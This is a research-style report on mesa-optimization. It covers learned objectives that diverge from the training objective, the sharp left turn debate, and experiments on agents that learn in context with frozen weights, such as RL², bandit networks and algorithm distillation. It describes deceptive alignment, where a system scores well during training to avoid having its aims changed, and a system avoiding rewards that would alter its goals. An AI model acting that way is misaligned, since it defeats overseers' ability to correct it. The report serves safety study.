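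The outer loop has $P$ bits to spend, and the environment contains $N$ different situations, each needing a completely different strategy. The outer loop can spend its bits on tuning those strategies directly. Or it can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a system that does $x$ bits of optimization by itself whenever it runs. What is left for tuning has to be shared among all $N$ situations, whereas the system can direct its run-time work entirely at the situation it is in. The best choice is

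$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

with $f(x)$ no larger than $P$. Hubinger and colleagues leave $f$ open. To see the model work, let $f(x)=x^2$ and $P=10{,}000$. The slope of the expression is $1-2x/N$, so the best $x$ is $N/2$, up to a ceiling of 100, where building the search procedure has used up the whole budget.

| Situations ($N$) | Best $x$ | Bits per situation, with run-time search | Bits per situation, without it |
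|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 (ceiling) | 100 | 10 |

Run-time search is hardly worth building for a system that faces only ten situations. But if the system faces a thousand, tuning it directly for each one would leave little effort per situation, so the outer loop does best by putting all its effort into the search.

This result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the situations have nothing in common. If a single strategy worked in all of them, the outer loop wouldn't have to divide its tuning, and the best $x$ would be half a bit however many situations there were. The second is that the amount of tuning needed to build a search procedure doesn't depend on $N$. Hubinger and colleagues defend this by arguing that optimization is a general method that looks much the same in every environment. But if each new kind of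 situation required its own addition to the search procedure, so that the tuning needed were $Nx^2$, the best $x$ would again be half a bit for every $N$.

They also note that limited computing power limits $x$. The limit could be low, because finding one strategy in a quadrillion by blind trial takes about a quadrillion tries. A system limited to 20 bits (about a million tries) would still get 29.6 bits per situation at $N=1{,}000$, nearly three times what it would get without searching. The model also assumes that the outer loop finds the best $x$. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and half of a search procedure may be useless, so training could stall before it reaches the best $x$.

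Even if all the assumptions hold, the $x$ bits could come from something other than search with a learned objective. The coin-flip network, for example, also narrows down possibilities at run time. The model therefore gives a decent reason to expect very diverse training to produce systems that adapt to their situation, but a weaker reason to expect those systems to have goals.

### Memory that outlasts an episode

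Hubinger and colleagues list the ability to save and recall information among the features that favour mesa-optimization. A network that has to answer in one pass can do only a fixed number of computation steps. If a network can store intermediate results, it can continue a search where it left off. They call a more extreme possibility, a network that keeps stored information from one episode to the next, "completely hypothetical".

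They return to this possibility when they discuss a race between two processes. A system may be working out what the training objective is while weight updates gradually change its learned objective to match. If it has memory across episodes, the system could build on its earlier thinking and learn faster than the updates could correct it.

Memory of this kind already exists. The model that did the simulated chores had records of earlier chores, and other agents write and revise their own notes. The weights in these systems are often frozen, in which case there are no weight updates for the memory to outpace.

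The chores experimenters also tried records and weight updates together, and found that records alone helped much more than updates alone. So memory can work faster than weight updates, at least over short series of tasks. However, only attempts that passed a check outside the model could go into the store, which kept the learning tied to the external measure of success. Whoever controls what a system may remember therefore has some control over what it gets better at, even if nobody knows its learned objective.

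Hubinger and colleagues also observe that having more memories than in training, or running for longer, is itself a change from the training conditions. This matters for step 4 because a system with a growing memory moves away from those conditions simply by being used, even if the outside world stays the same.

### What the later learning serves

Their best-known example is a maze. During training, every door is red and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, so an agent that aims at doors and an agent that aims at red things get the same score. Then someone puts the agent in mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. The agent might still go reliably to doors. It might instead go reliably to red objects, in which case it has kept its skill at mazes but uses it for something its designers didn't intend. It might also stop working well.

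The agent in Hubinger and colleagues' example doesn't learn during use, so this extension of the example uses invented numbers. Suppose the agent aims at red things and remembers a maze's layout from one attempt to the next. Each attempt ends when the agent reaches a red object or a door, or when time runs out.

| Attempts already made in this maze | Reaches a red object | Reaches a door (the training objective) |
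|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 70% | 12% |
| 20 | 95% | 2% |

At first the agent often goes through a door by accident while looking for something red. It does this less as it learns the maze. After twenty attempts, its success rate has risen by 55 percentage points if success means reaching a red object, and fallen by 23 if it means reaching a door. Someone who saw only the door scores would conclude that the agent was forgetting how to navigate mazes.

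An agent with a fixed habit of walking towards anything red would also score badly here, but it wouldn't get steadily worse, because its habit doesn't improve. The score falls over time because the learning agent gets better at pursuing a misplaced aim.

Suppose the agent also receives its reward as an input, as the recurrent networks of 2016 did. It goes to a red object and gets no reward, then later passes through a blue door and gets a reward of 1. It could learn from this to look for blue doors, and it would then be improving at the training objective. Step 3 does not follow in this case, because the reward input still gives the agent information about the training objective, even with frozen weights.

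Whether the agent uses this input depends on its training. If red doors always brought the reward, the reward signal added no information beyond the colour, so the outer loop put no pressure on the agent to use it. For the agent to learn to use the signal, training would have to vary what earns the reward, with red doors in one maze, blue doors in the next and perhaps a key in a third. A fixed preference in the weights would then fail for the same reason that memorising one straight line failed in the line-fitting example, and the agent would have to find out in each maze what earned the reward.

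An agent trained that way would track the signal it receives, which isn't the same as tracking doors. If a faulty sensor also registered 1 whenever the agent stood in a particular corner, the agent could learn to stand in the corner. An agent that receives no reward after training has to rely on some internal stand-in for success. Language-model agents are usually in between, because they get instructions, error messages and user complaints, which give partial information about success.

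Hubinger and colleagues argue that a system that learns about its training objective might adopt that objective as its own, or might keep its original aim and store what it learned as a fact about the world. A system that keeps its original aim has a reason to score well until the threat of change is gone, if it also pursues that aim across training updates and understands that low scores will lead to changes in its weights. They call this *deceptive alignment*, and in 2019 they presented it as a hypothetical.

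### Search and control

Hubinger and colleagues reserve the term "optimizer" for systems that search through options and compare them by an explicitly represented objective. Good performance isn't enough. In their example, a bottle cap keeps water in without searching for ways to do so. A thermostat is harder to classify. It repeatedly corrects the temperature towards a target, but it never compares plans, so what it does is control rather than search.

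If a frozen network gets better at a task, that doesn't show that it searches. A network that tries two slot machines and settles on the better one is acting on what it has observed, as any competent player must. An agent playing the video game Pong must likewise act on where it sees the ball.

Another example is a network that predicts the weather. If rain in some region always lasts two days, the network will learn that fact during training. If each rainy day makes further rain more likely, the frozen network's forecasts of rain will improve as a wet spell continues, which looks a little like learning. If the patterns keep changing, the network has to keep picking up new ones, and a good forecaster begins to resemble a general learning procedure. The network doesn't need goals of its own in any of these cases. Researchers disagree about where language models fall in this range of cases,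 and about whether they learn new tasks from context or only recognise old ones.

This undermines step 2 as Hubinger and colleagues define it. It weakens the conclusion less, because a controller can learn too. A thermostat that learns how quickly a house warms up and how much heat escapes in a wind will get better at holding its sensor at 20 degrees. If the sensor hangs next to a lamp, the thermostat will get better at keeping the rest of the house too cold. It can improve at the wrong thing in this way without any search. But it can't find an entirely new way to warm the sensor, whereas a system that searches through plans might. Search therefore affects how far the improvement could go and how surprising its results could be.

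Hubinger and colleagues concede part of this. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

### If training never stops

Step 3 starts when training ends, so an obvious remedy is to keep the outer loop running while the system is in use. People have disagreed about whether this removes the problem, partly because they have meant different things by "continual training."

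On one view, a system needs an inner criterion only because some information arrives after its weights are set. If the outer loop could fully re-optimise the weights before each action, using everything known so far, the weights would already reflect that information. If the system still did the wrong thing, the cause would be the training objective, not a gap between it and the learned objective.

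The opposing view starts from how online training works in practice. A standard update for training with rewards is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,r_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t)$$

The system takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. The weights then move a small step, of size $\eta$, towards making well-rewarded actions more likely. This is the same process as ordinary training, except that it doesn't stop, so if ordinary training can produce a system with its own criterion, this can too. Each update also comes too late to help with the action that prompted it, so when a task requires learning before acting, the system must still do that learning itself.

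Both views are right about the case they describe, but only small steps are practical for a large network, so online training corrects the learned objective gradually. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the maze agent masters a layout in 20 attempts, while the weight updates need 1,000 attempts to change its aim from red things to doors. If it gets a new maze every 20 attempts, its door score could fall within each maze but rise slowly over fifty mazes. The correction also depends on someone continuing to measure whether the agent reaches doors.

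### The evolution analogy

Human evolution is the usual example of the argument. Natural selection is the outer loop, reproductive success is the training objective, and the human brain is the mesa-optimizer. People learned to make contraceptives, and many use them to have fewer children than they could. Hubinger and colleagues call this only "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that this can happen.

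*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) relies much more on this argument. Soares expects that an AI system will at some point start to generalise well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training for its most impressive feats. Soares also expects that, at the same time, its seemingly reliable good behaviour will fail to carry over, and calls this the *sharp left turn*. Soares reasons that failed predictions correct a system's false beliefs, but do not correct an aim that merely happened to fit the training tasks.

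Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that humans changed so suddenly for a reason specific to evolution. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Assuming, conservatively, two updates a second, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one update in the same time. Once culture began to pass on even a ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genetic changes could.

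Pope argues that AI developers have no such reserve to release. They put most of their computing power into one large training run and don't discard billions of steps of inner learning for each step of the outer loop. To repeat what happened to humans, they would have to take an inner learner whose objective contains no trace of human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer loop, and then leave it unsupervised.

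This is a good argument against expecting a jump of the same size. It is less reassuring about the direction of improvement, since the agent in the maze needs only twenty attempts to get worse at finding doors. Persistent memory also removes a limit rather like the one Pope describes. A frozen model that loses its context after every session resembles an animal whose knowledge dies with it, and a store of notes works somewhat like culture. The gain is much smaller, though, because the model has already learned from an enormous amount of human text, and notes on a few dozen chores add only a little to that. Pope does allow that AI progress could become very fast in other ways, such as AI systems contributing to AI research or deliberately gathering new data to learn from.

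Pope also objects to treating modern life as a test of a system that evolution had finished training. People today grew up in the modern environment, and rewards and experience there shaped what they value. This objection applies to step 4 of the general argument, which assumes that the learned objective stays the same while the system learns. If aims also change with experience, later learning could move them closer to the training objective or further from it.

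Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, raises a different objection to the analogy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's.) The analogy requires an automated search, the outer loop, to do most of the designing of a learning algorithm that people don't understand, and this algorithm must then work without the search. Byrnes thinks engineers are more likely to write the learning algorithm themselves, because learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles and take a lot of computation to run, which makes a blind search through millions of them wasteful. Byrnes would compare the human genome to an engineer's code, a human lifetime to a training run, and evolution only to the engineers.

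Byrnes also thinks it is hard to train a system both to know a great deal and to be good at learning. If the task is to answer questions on a biology textbook, a system that already knows biology has little need to learn from the book. Training on random programs, as with the network that went on to read Wikipedia, solves half of this problem, because prior knowledge doesn't help with those programs. Byrnes's harder case is a system that starts with broad knowledge and can keep adding to it indefinitely with frozen weights. In 2021 Byrnes doubted that GPT-3's successors could do this, partly because their context was finite. Persistent memory has since loosened this limit, although the model can still read only part of its stored memory at a time.

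Byrnes expects a kind of system in which a reward function or some other "steering system" keeps guiding the learner while it works, so the learner's aims come from a lifetime of signals. Byrnes acknowledges that this changes the problem without removing it. Someone who has never taken an addictive drug may avoid it because it would change what they want. Similarly, a system that could foresee how a reward would change its aims might avoid situations where it would receive that reward.

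In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) later rebuilt Soares's argument without evolution. An imaginary designer called Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago, intending them to pass on their genes. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and a set of drives, such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain, and checks that these work well in the Africa of the time. She leaves, and returns to find ice cream, video games and birth control. The drives are unchanged and the learning ability has worked very well, but people have used it to create options she never tested the drives against. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift. The example supports step 4 even for systems whose designers wrote the learning algorithm and chose the rewards with care.

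According to Byrnes, such a shift requires a system to generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them. In Byrnes's view, Pope's account of culture covers how ideas are passed on but neglects how they are selected and built upon. At the beginning of 2025, Byrnes wrote that publicly available models could accumulate what they learned only within a context window or through further training. That is out of date for agents that keep notes, some of which can also revise entries that turn out to be wrong. Keeping notes doesn't ensure that an agent chooses well what to keep, and one that keeps bad lessons may get worse by every measure.

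Those who are more optimistic reply that learning what people want is often easier than learning how to achieve it. Most people don't know how to make a deadly virus, but they know they don't want one made. A system that has absorbed such preferences could therefore apply them to abilities it acquires later. Byrnes accepts that a robust motivation to be helpful would guide a system in many new situations, but doubts that training will produce one robust enough to survive repeated changes in what the system knows and can do. Supervision could make up for some of this weakness. Ev was away for 100,000 years, while the operators of an AI agent can check every day what it has learned, if they can understand it and the agent doesn't learn faster than they can check.

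## Experiments with agents that learn while their weights are frozen

The argument about learned objectives concerns agents that keep learning after training. In November 2016, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (*RL²*) and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (*Learning to reinforcement learn*) described small agents of this kind with nearly the same design. Both groups trained recurrent networks with rewards on many related tasks, then froze the weights and measured whether the networks still improved on tasks that were not in their training.

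### The design, step by step

1. The training program draws a task at random, such as a row of slot machines with particular payout rates, and resets the network's memory state.
2. At each step the network receives the current observation (if the task has one), its own last action and the reward that action brought.
3. From this input and its memory state, the network computes a new memory state and a probability for each action. The program picks the next action using those probabilities.
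4. If an attempt ends, for instance because the agent has reached the target in a maze, the agent starts again in the same maze and keeps its memory state.
5. After a batch of tasks, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over a whole task.
6. Once training is over, the experimenters set the learning rate to zero and run the network on new tasks.

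Training counts the reward from the whole task, so later rewards can make up for time spent exploring early on. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that exploration therefore doesn't need a separate reward.

The reward input in step 2 is essential. When Wang and colleagues removed only this input, the network did no better than chance on any of their slot-machine tasks.

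### One run on two slot machines

In Wang and colleagues' first experiment, each task was a pair of slot machines, which researchers call a two-armed bandit. Each machine paid out with its own fixed probability between 0 and 1, and the network got 100 pulls per pair. The network trained on 20,000 pairs, or two million pulls.

Suppose the left machine pays out 25% of the time and the right one 75%. The table shows the start of an invented run. The last two columns give an ideal learner's estimates, calculated with the same rule as for the coin with an unknown bias.

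| Pull | Machine | Payout | Estimate for left | Estimate for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Right | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Right | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Right | 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 5 | Left | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 6 | Right | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 7 | Left | 0 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 8 | Right | 1 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Trying the left machine again at pull 5 makes sense, because one failure is weak evidence and 95 pulls remain afterwards. By pull 8 there is less reason to check it again, and that reason keeps weakening as the right machine pays out and fewer pulls remain. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018) shows real runs that follow this pattern. With payout rates of 25% and 75%, the network soon settled on the better machine. With 60% and 40%, it kept trying both for longer.

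None of this changes the weights. The network has 48 memory units of a type called LSTM, which update as follows:

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tanh(W_{xc}x_t+W_{hc}h_{t-1}+b_c),\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, including the last action and its reward, $c_t$ is the list of 48 stored numbers, and $h_t$ is what the units pass on to the rest of the network. The *gates* $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are values between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to let in and how much to pass on. The network computes them from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ at every step, and $\odot$ means multiplying element by element. The weights $W$ and $b$ are the same at pull 100 as at pull 1, but $c_t$ is different after a payout than after a failure, which changes the probabilities for the next pull.

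To see this happen, the researchers plotted the network's activity along the two directions in which it varied most. As evidence came in, the activity moved towards one of two endpoints, one for each machine. When the payout rates were close, it sometimes moved towards the wrong endpoint first, then turned back as later payouts contradicted the early ones.

When the run ends, the program resets the memory to its starting value, which erases everything the network learned about these two machines. Only what is stored in the weights remains, such as how long to keep exploring and how strongly to react to a failure.

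### How well the learned procedures worked

Both groups compared their networks with hand-designed bandit algorithms. *Thompson sampling* draws a random guess for each machine's payout rate from the current beliefs and plays the machine with the highest guess. *UCB* adds a bonus to the estimate for machines it has tried less often. The *Gittins index* gives each machine a score that includes the value of what a pull might reveal. Playing the machine with the highest score is Bayes-optimal when play goes on forever and later rewards count for less.

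In Wang and colleagues' test on 300 new pairs of machines, the network lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB but more than the Gittins index. That result averages the five best of 100 training settings, so a typical setting would have done worse. Duan and colleagues used more machines, and the table below gives the total payouts they reported. The last column, calculated for this report, shows the average total for a player who knew the best machine from the start.

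| Machines | Pulls | Random play | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | RL² | Best machine every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 | 416.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 98.0 |
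| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 | 490.2 |

With five machines, the network collected an average reward of 0.67 per pull over 10 pulls, 0.79 over 100 and 0.80 over 500, against a ceiling of 0.83. Most of the improvement came within the first hundred pulls. The network could slightly outperform the Gittins index because hand-designed methods like it are designed for long-run play.

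With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network did clearly worse than the Gittins strategy. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate that strategy instead of learning from rewards, and it then matched the strategy on new tasks. The network's weights could therefore hold a good enough learning procedure, but reward training in the outer loop had not produced it.

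A similar pattern appeared in random environments with ten states and five actions, where the agent also had to learn where each action led. Over 10 attempts, the network collected more total reward than the best hand-designed method (156.2 versus 150.2). Over 100 attempts, it collected less than the best hand-designed method (1,913.7 versus 1,973.9).

Duan and colleagues' hardest test was a maze that the agent saw from the inside, as images. During training it got two attempts at each maze, and in testing it got five at each of 1,000 new ones. The average length of a successful path was:

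| Attempt | Small mazes (as in training) | Larger mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 180.1 |
| 2 | 39.1 | 151.8 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 169.3 |
| 4 | 43.5 | 162.3 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 169.3 |

All the improvement came between the first attempt and the second. After that, paths became slightly longer again. Training had never rewarded the network for its performance on a third attempt, so it did not push the network to learn to refine its route further. Sometimes the agent also forgot where the target was and explored again. These figures come from the best training run, and the runs varied greatly.

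### Learning that fits the training tasks

A learned procedure can do better than a general-purpose one when the tasks share a pattern. Wang and colleagues linked the two machines so that their payout rates always added up to 100%, so every pull gave information about both. When tested on linked machines, networks trained on them did about as well as the Gittins index and better than a network trained on unlinked machines. But they did worse than that network on unlinked machines, much as the theory of mismatched priors predicts.

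Another experiment required the agent to give up immediate reward to gain information. One of ten machines paid 5 per pull and the other nine paid 1. An eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount identified the machine that paid 5. With five pulls, checking the ten machines one by one earns 11 on average, while playing the eleventh machine first and then the one it identifies earns 20.55. The trained network used the second strategy. Thompson sampling and UCB didn't, because they aren't built to use one machine's payout to learn about another.

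The 2018 experiments included two machines whose payout rates sometimes held steady and sometimes kept switching. The network learned faster during the unstable periods, as people do. Its effective learning rate within a task was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 that the outer loop had used to train the weights. About 37% of its memory units tracked the instability, and the network learned more slowly when the researchers suppressed the two units that tracked it most strongly. This is good evidence that the fast learning depends on a separate mechanism in the network's activations.

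Wang and colleagues also adapted an experiment in which the psychologist Harry Harlow offered monkeys pairs of unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. The network chose repeatedly between two new pictures, one of which always brought a reward. The first choice had to be a guess, but the best networks picked the right picture every time after that. Only 14 of 50 training runs produced a network that good.

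### The 2020 dispute over what had emerged

Matthew Botvinick, the senior author of the 2018 paper, described the result in an interview as a second learning algorithm that arose without anyone trying to build one. This led to an argument among AI safety researchers in 2020. Some saw the networks as a fairly clear example of mesa-optimizers, and as tentative evidence that training tends strongly to produce them.

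Others replied that basic theory already predicted the result. When an agent cannot observe everything that matters, its best action depends on what it has seen so far. A network without memory can't average more than half a payout per pull across random pairs of machines, so any training that exceeds this average must produce a network that reacts to past payouts. On this view, people who changed their minds about mesa-optimization because of these experiments had misjudged what the theory implied.

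The objection is right about the best strategy, but it leaves open whether training will find that strategy. In the experiments, the outer loop found good learning procedures on small problems, but it fell short with 50 machines and failed in most runs of the picture task. The learning also depended on the memory, the reward input and the related tasks that the experimenters had supplied.

The dispute was partly about words. Critics said the network merely conditions its actions on observations, while others said it runs a learning algorithm. Both descriptions can be true of the same computation, and the main critic accepted that the network learned through changes in its activations.

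Another objection was that the learned procedure might be simple. In the picture task, a network could succeed by repeating whichever choice last brought a reward, which requires neither a plan nor a goal. Defenders of the result answered that networks trained on bandit tasks do something more complex, because their memory tracks the quantities a Bayesian learner would track. Even if that is so, a network can track those quantities without searching through options.

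One experiment seems to come closer to search. The agent chooses between two actions, each of which usually leads to its own destination but a quarter of the time leads to the other action's destination. One destination gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the better destination changes from task to task. Suppose the agent chooses an action, ends up at the other action's usual destination, and gets a reward. An agent that repeats rewarded actions will choose the same action again, while one that uses knowledge of where actions lead will switch to the other action. The trained network switched, although the algorithm that trained it used no model of the task.

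Neuroscientists usually read this pattern as a sign of planning, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge other interpretations. An agent could infer which destination currently gives more reward and have a ready-made habit for each of the two cases. It would behave the same way as an agent that compares plans, and earn about as much reward. The experiment therefore can't establish that the network searches through possible plans.

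These tests also can't distinguish the training objective from a learned one, because the networks still received the true reward after every action at test time, and the same behaviour earned it as in training.

### Comparing the network's memory with a Bayesian's

Mikulik and colleagues tested the claim about Bayesian statistics directly. They chose 14 kinds of task for which they could calculate the ideal agent, ten of them prediction problems and four of them two-machine bandits. Then they asked whether the trained network and the ideal agent could *simulate* each other, an idea from theoretical computer science. Agent M simulates agent N if there is a translation $\phi$ from N's memory states to M's such that:

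- whenever an observation moves N from one state to another, the same observation moves M between the translated states;
- in matching states, both agents give the same outputs.

In practice, they accepted approximate matches. They gave both agents the same histories, trained a small extra network to translate one agent's states into the other's, and checked the translation on 500 new histories. They then put the translated state into the other agent and compared the resulting outputs.

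The two agents' behaviour was almost indistinguishable, even when the researchers ran networks trained on 20-step tasks for 30 steps. The ideal agent also simulated the trained network very well, but the network simulated the ideal agent less accurately. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the network stores distinctions it doesn't need. For example, it may keep track of the order of coin flips as well as the counts. One state of the ideal agent would then correspond to several states of the network, and no single translation could be right for all of them.

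Similar memory states alone would have been weak evidence. Even some untrained networks had states that translated well into the ideal agent's, probably because a large random network turns almost every history into a distinct pattern, from which a translator can recover the counts. The outputs are stronger evidence, because only trained networks acted on their memory as a Bayesian would.

This largely supports the reply about Bayesian statistics, at least for small problems where the ideal solution is known. It provides little evidence about search, because the ideal bandit player in this comparison didn't look ahead while playing. Mikulik and colleagues had calculated its Gittins indices beforehand, since working out all possible futures at every pull would have taken far too long. The player only had to update its counts, look up two scores and choose the arm with the higher one. A network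 that matches this player could likewise have all the planning already built into its weights.

### Imitating another algorithm's progress

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, found a way to produce such a learner without rewarding it at all. First, they trained a separate agent on each of many tasks with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and recorded everything it did, from clumsy beginnings to good play. Then they trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records, minimising

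$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

where $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is the record of task $n$ up to that point, with its actions and rewards, and $o_t^{(n)}$ is the current observation. The record given to the transformer has to span several attempts. Within a single attempt the recorded agent hardly changes, so predicting its actions requires only copying its current habits. Across attempts, it gets better, and the transformer must predict a slightly better agent than the one it has just seen.

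After training, the transformer acts in a new task and reads a record of its own actions and rewards. Its performance improved in several environments while its weights stayed frozen. In one, the agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal on a 9-by-9 grid, knowing only its own position and whether it has received a reward. Laskin and colleagues report that the transformer needed less experience to learn than the algorithm it had imitated.

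Laskin and colleagues also trained a second transformer only on records of expert play. It did poorly on a bandit with ten machines and 100 pulls, which fits the explanation that expert records contain no progress to imitate. In another test, they changed the odds after training, so that the even-numbered machines were better 95% of the time instead of the odd-numbered ones. The first transformer and RL² both learned well under the old odds, but the transformer did better under the new ones.

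The recorded agents trained until they reached the best strategy and stopped improving, and imitating them doesn't train the transformer to go beyond that level. The transformer is trained to predict accurately, and its reward rises in a new task because the recorded agents' rewards rose. If the records showed agents getting better at something undesirable, the transformer would presumably learn to improve at that.

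### Larger agents and models of the world

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) returned to training with rewards, at a much larger scale. It had a transformer memory and was trained on a vast range of automatically generated tasks in a simulated 3D world. It could improve at unfamiliar tasks within a few attempts. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* describes the earlier work that led to it, including RL².

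*Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer picture of the limits of learning with frozen weights. It studies *world models*, networks that predict what an action will do. In its grid world, hidden rules change the effect of each command, for example by rotating the direction of movement. Training used only one rule at a time. In testing, two rules applied at once, and the frozen model had to infer their joint effect from examples of random actions and their results.

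The model predicted 31.6% of outcomes correctly without examples and 69.3% with 256. Yan and colleagues altered the examples in a separate set of runs to find out what the model was using. They also had a planner use the predictions to steer towards a goal.

| Examples given to the frozen model | Correct predictions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| 256 under the right rules | 69.1% | 42.3% |
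| The same 256 in reverse order | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| 256 from a different map, right rules | 69.1% | 40.8% |
| One example, repeated | 36.8% | 8.2% |
| 256 from the same map, wrong rules | 22.0% | 2.4% |

The model was evidently learning the rules and not the layout of the map, since examples from another map improved its predictions just as much as examples from the same map. It also relied on the examples it was given, so it did worse with the wrong ones than with none.

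This ability came from the outer loop. In models trained with the least computation, accuracy was 30.5% with or without 256 examples. With the most computation, it was 69.1% with the examples and 34.6% without. The gains leveled off near 70%, and further training did some harm. The examples raised the share of goals reached by 45.9 percentage points at the peak, but by only 26.6 points in the largest training run. A planner with perfect information about distances to the goal showed the same decline, which suggests that the predictions were the problem. The model kept improving on the rules it trained on while its error on unseen pairs rose.

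In a second environment, with a key and a locked door, the benefit of 256 examples for prediction grew by 75.7 points from the smallest training run to the largest. A planner with perfect distance information reached nearly every goal in this environment. When the improvement stops therefore depends a good deal on the environment. The experimenters collected the examples in both environments with random actions, so these models, unlike the bandit networks, never had to decide what to explore.

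Language-model agents can also learn from their own trial and error without weight changes. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) let agents attempt each of 749 programming tasks several times, with the record of earlier attempts in the context. The success rate was 5.3% without the record and 76.4% with it. On six text-adventure games, the average score rose from 18.5 to 45.6. The records were typically 60 to 600 turns long, and when Gou and colleagues removed them, the gains disappeared, just as the 2016 networks lost theirs at a reset. On the programming tasks, each record came from the same task being tested and could contain a repair that had already worked. Much of that gain may therefore come from reusing a known solution, which is much easier than learning to solve new problems.

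## Experiments on what language-model networks compute when they learn from context

Researchers trained the recurrent networks of 2016 on tasks built to require learning. A language model instead trains by predicting the next piece of text across a huge number of documents, but its training has the same two loops. Each document has its own regularities, such as the names of its characters, the layout of its tables or the meaning of a term defined in its opening paragraph. The weights can't already hold these for a document the model has never seen, so the model can predict the later parts well only by using the earlier ones. In effect, each document is a task. Its beginning is the experience $D_T$, and the rest supplies the fresh problems on which training measures the loss.

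Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described text prediction in these terms when they introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, and they called the inner loop "in-context learning". To test whether GPT-3 could learn something unfamiliar, they made up word puzzles and put an instruction and some solved examples in the prompt. The table shows how often the model solved three kinds of puzzle.

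| Puzzle | No example | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove symbols inserted between the letters | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Undo a rotation ("lyinevitab" to "inevitably") | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Reverse a word ("stcejbo" to "objects") | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Larger models gained more from the same examples. Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 seemed to learn these puzzles at test time, because it could rarely solve them without examples and such puzzles are unlikely to occur in ordinary text. They couldn't rule out that some did occur, and they left open whether in-context learning in general means learning new tasks or recognising old ones. Success rates alone can't answer that question, so researchers began to study the computation inside the network.

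### Attention as a step of gradient descent

GPT-3 is a transformer. The part of a transformer that connects different places in a text is called *attention*. The text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network represents each token as a list of numbers. From each list it computes three more: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To update one position, it multiplies that position's query by the key of each earlier position, which gives a matching score. It then adds up the values, weighted by their scores. Standard attention first puts the scores through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive shares that add up to one. *Linear* attention leaves this out:

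$$\text{output}=\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q)$$

Now suppose the context contains $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its answer $y_i$, and the network has to forecast the answer for a new input $x_q$. An ordinary learning program could fit a line $y=wx$ by gradient descent on the squared error:

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N (wx_i-y_i)^2,\qquad w_{\text{new}}=w-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (wx_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

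Starting from $w=0$, one step of size $\eta$ gives $w_{\text{new}}=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. The forecast for the new input is therefore

$$w_{\text{new}}\,x_q=\sum_i \Big(\frac{\eta}{N}\,y_i\Big)(x_i\,x_q)$$

This is linear attention with the inputs as keys, the new input as the query and the scaled answers as values. The layer makes the same prediction as a line fitted by one step of gradient descent, although its weights stay frozen and it never computes $w$ separately.

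With two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and a step size of 0.4, the products $y_ix_i$ are 2 and 8. Their average is 5, so the step gives $w=0.4\times5=2$, and the forecast for 3 is $2\times3=6$. The attention layer computes the same forecast differently. Its values are $0.2\times2=0.4$ and $0.2\times4=0.8$, and its matching scores are $1\times3=3$ and $2\times3=6$. Multiplying each value by its score and adding the results gives $0.4\times3+0.8\times6=6$.

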